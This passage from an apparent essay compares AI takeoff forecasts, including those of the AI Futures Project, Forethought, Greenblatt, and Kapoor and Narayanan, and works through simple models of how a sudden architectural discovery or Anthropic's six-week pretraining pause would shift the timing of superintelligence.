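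Others have reached similar dates. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, though largely because of the same METR report. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano, who argued for gradual progress in the debate with Yudkowsky, now sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year. His forecast, like the others, assumes that nobody slows development.

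The AI Futures Project's methods account for faster progress along the present path but barely account for a sudden discovery. An extrapolated trend reflects a new architecture or learning rule only after someone has discovered it. The full model varies its settings from run to run, so progress is extremely fast in some runs, but even in those runs research improves step by step.

### Forethought's estimate of the size of an explosion

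Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) covers what happens after AI research is automated, not when that will happen. Its model combines the initial speed-up, the returns to research (*r*) and the distance to the limits of software. Forethought chose a range for each, drew values from the ranges many times, and counted how often each outcome occurred.

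The result is a probability of about 60% that AI makes more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about 20% that it makes more than ten. A "year of progress" means what better software and more chips together have recently achieved in a year, so software would have to make up for the lack of additional chips.

For the third input, Forethought assumes that software can become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches its limits. Effective computation for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this range equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. The calculation gives equal probability to equal ratios, so a limit of 6 to 8 years of progress is as likely as one of 12 to 16. The limit exceeds ten years of progress in only about 48% of cases. In the rest, software could not make ten years of progress in one year however fast it improved.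 The 20% figure therefore depends heavily on the limit, which nobody has measured, and a wider range would make the most extreme outcomes more likely.

Forethought's model allows for far better learners, but it reaches them through a series of doublings in software efficiency. A single discovery that made software 1,000 times as efficient would immediately cover three of the 6 to 16 years of progress.

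### Greenblatt's four or five years in one

Ryan Greenblatt, who had disagreed with Byrnes about a sudden takeoff, gave a forecast in an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*. He expects AI research to be fully automated around 2030 or 2031. His median estimate is that the following year would bring four or five years of progress.

His median date for AI that beats people at every job is around 2033, but he says that if he saw AI research fully automated, he would expect such AI probably within a year. These statements are compatible because the gap between two median dates can differ from the median wait between the events. Suppose there are three equally likely cases, with automation in 2028, 2031 or 2040, and AI that beats people at every job 1, 3 or 1 years later, respectively. The median dates are then 2031 and 2034, three years apart, although the median wait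 is only one year. A forecaster who adds the median of one input to the median of the next can therefore be off by years.

Greenblatt argues for the speed-up by comparing GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, with Anthropic's Mythos, which took a little over 1,000 times as many. For AI to repeat that advance without more chips, better algorithms and data would have to make up the whole difference in computation. Greenblatt estimates that fitting five years of overall progress into one year would require roughly eight years of algorithmic progress in that year. He thinks developers could now train a model somewhat better than GPT-4 with the computation used for GPT-3, and he takes this as evidence that algorithms can make up the difference.

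Greenblatt's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that algorithms deserved so much of the credit, because AI companies have also spent billions of dollars on examples and exercises from human experts. Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computation, and that having only a quarter as much expert data would have made little difference. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of world output, yet the economy would stop without it. That is a good objection to measuring importance by spending, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's other claim, that researchers and AI now know much better which exercises to make.

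Greenblatt thinks the part of AI research most likely to hold AI back is judgement about very large experiments, which a company can run only a few times. A new architecture would need this kind of experiment. He expects companies to get around the problem partly by training smaller models more often.

Most of his forecast relies on many ordinary discoveries. He considers machine learning a shallow field compared with mathematics, and thinks that its improvements usually add up without much interference and that good intuition about experiments matters more than deep insight. But he has also allowed for a sudden discovery. In August 2025, he wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that most scenarios with full automation before 2028 involved a fairly large breakthrough that broke the trend. Fifteen months later, the AI Futures Project reached a date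 of 2027 by extending trends alone, so an early date no longer implies that a forecaster expects a breakthrough.

### Why others expect slower effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider advanced AI transformative. But they think people and organisations will determine how quickly it changes society. For example, AI may find drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They treat this delay as a problem to work on, and ask whether computer simulations or different rules could make testing faster.

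*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by two of the same authors, had already developed this view. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative too, but "normal" in the paper's sense because people did not have to think of them as a separate, superintelligent species.

This view is partly compatible with the fast forecasts. If AI became vastly better at research in 2028 and hospitals, courts and factories took twenty years to change, each side would have been right about what it forecast. They would still disagree about whether a superintelligence would have to wait for those institutions.

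Kapoor and colleagues also have doubts about the first input, the date of automation. Most tests of AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, and the team sees a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In the team's own first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The team takes recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.

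Architecture search falls mostly on the easier side of this divide, because every candidate gets a score. AI might therefore find a much better architecture while still poor at open-ended research. Deciding what kind of architecture to look for, or which unpromising one deserves a large experiment, is much more open-ended. Kapoor and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out a sudden find, but they would expect its effects on society to meet the same delays as any other improvement.

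Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, criticises the AI Futures Project's forecast more directly. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, so its report doesn't cover how quickly an automated researcher would become an expert in every other field. People who expect slow progress often think that gaining this expertise requires data from outside AI research, which more AI research cannot supply.

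Tadepalli also thinks the reported speed-ups are too high. He calculates that if AI really made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to use current models instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast, compared with the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the survey does not measure how much earlier models helped. He expects the true speed-up to be somewhat higher.

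Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in November 2026, sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he does not dismiss the possibility of an explosion within about two years.

The record of recent forecasts is a reason to be careful with predictions of slow progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Professional-level forecasters did worst, AI experts did better, and mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, though only slightly. Patel has since changed his mind as well, and says in *Responding to objections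 to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030. But people who underestimated the progress of AI tools weren't necessarily wrong about how fast AI research would go without people, because nobody has yet observed such research.

### What a sudden find does to a forecast

The possibility of a sudden discovery affects the range of a forecast more than its median. Suppose a forecaster ignores such discoveries and spreads the probability of superintelligence's arrival evenly from the start of 2030 to the start of 2050. The median is 2040, and the middle 90% runs from 2031 to 2049. The forecaster then assigns a 10% chance to a discovery that brings superintelligence at the start of 2028, and spreads the other 90% as before. The median moves 13 months earlier, to late 2038, while the early end of the range moves three years earlier, to 2028.

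The range can also extend later. A forecaster who suspects, like Byrnes, that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm has to consider that the right one may take a long time to find. If the forecaster also assigns a 10% chance to a delay until 2060, the median returns to exactly 2040, while the range runs from 2028 to 2060. Two people can therefore agree on the median but disagree about whether to prepare for 2028.

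Discovering a better architecture or learning algorithm would change slow forecasts the most. In a forecast with a median of 2040, such a discovery could bring superintelligence forward by more than a decade. If automated research is likely to arrive in 2027 anyway, the discovery can save only months before that date. It could still matter afterwards by making the speed-up larger or by raising the limit at which progress slows down.

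The 10% is invented, and past searches don't provide a better number. Reasoning models are a more useful guide to what a new way of training can do. Greenblatt thinks developers could probably have got interesting results in mathematics by training GPT-3 to reason, years before anyone did. This supports the idea that good methods can arrive late. But he attributes the delay largely to the need to fix bugs, find the right settings and work out other details, which would also slow down the use of a new architecture. When reasoning models arrived, progress accelerated, but no one system left all the others far behind.

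### How much warning there would be

On the present path, the acceleration of AI research gives warning. The AI Futures Project did not expect a 1.7-fold speed-up so soon, but its forecast still leaves some months between that measurement and a superhuman researcher. After a sudden discovery, the earlier trend would not help predict progress, and any warning would have to come from the work needed to turn the discovery into a large model.

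Training is part of that work. If a leading model takes 90 days to train and a new method needs a tenth of the computation, a company can match that model in nine days on the same chips. If the method needs a hundredth, training would take less than a day. Larger efficiency gains therefore leave less time for warning during training. The company could also use the full 90 days to train a far stronger model, which would leave more time but end in a larger jump in capability.

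Researchers would first run tests on small models, which could reveal an advantage that grows with scale, as with the transformer. They might know of this advantage weeks or months before the full-size model was ready. Outsiders would probably learn of it much later, since companies have strong reasons to keep such a discovery secret.

If a company published a graph of its pretraining loss over time, a much better architecture might appear as a sharp break in the curve before the model had any visible effect outside the company. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses such a graph from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Progress on this measure has accelerated remarkably over the past year or so. But Pachocki acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses advances outside pretraining.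 It would miss, for example, a learning rule that helped a model only in later training.

### Why a six-week delay might cost only a few days

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the main purpose was to improve security and alignment. In a statement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

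The main reason is that Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep running experiments during the six weeks, and the new model can use whatever they discover. The company loses only the extra help the new model would have given during that time.

If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the existing one does, and everything else stays the same, a delay of *D* days costs

*D* × (1 − 1/*s*)

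days. With *D* at 42, a loss of two to three days corresponds to an *s* of about 1.05 to 1.08. This is a simplification of the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows what the small figure implies: one new model improves the pace of research by only a few per cent over the model already in use.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give a similar explanation for another result from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. They used it to test Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using each new AI model for AI research. In the forecasts, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only 126 days and a 14-day wait by only 37, because researchers can keep using the best AI model already available, which is only slightly behind.

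These delays are longer than the waits themselves because the lost time accumulates as each new model has to wait. Anthropic's six-week delay affects a single training run, so Lifland expects a 14-day wait throughout takeoff to matter more, postponing the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

A sudden discovery would break the assumption that the next model is only slightly better. Suppose small experiments have revealed a new architecture, and the first large model to use it would double the pace of research. By the formula, the six-week delay would then set research back 21 days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the delay would set it back about 38 days, nearly the full six weeks. Work with the old models could not replace that training run, though the researchers could use the time to improve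 the design.

The estimate of two to three days is therefore reasonable for gradual progress but could be more than ten times too low for a breakthrough that has to wait for pretraining. The same delay would give up to six more weeks of warning, but only to people who already knew the results of the small experiments.
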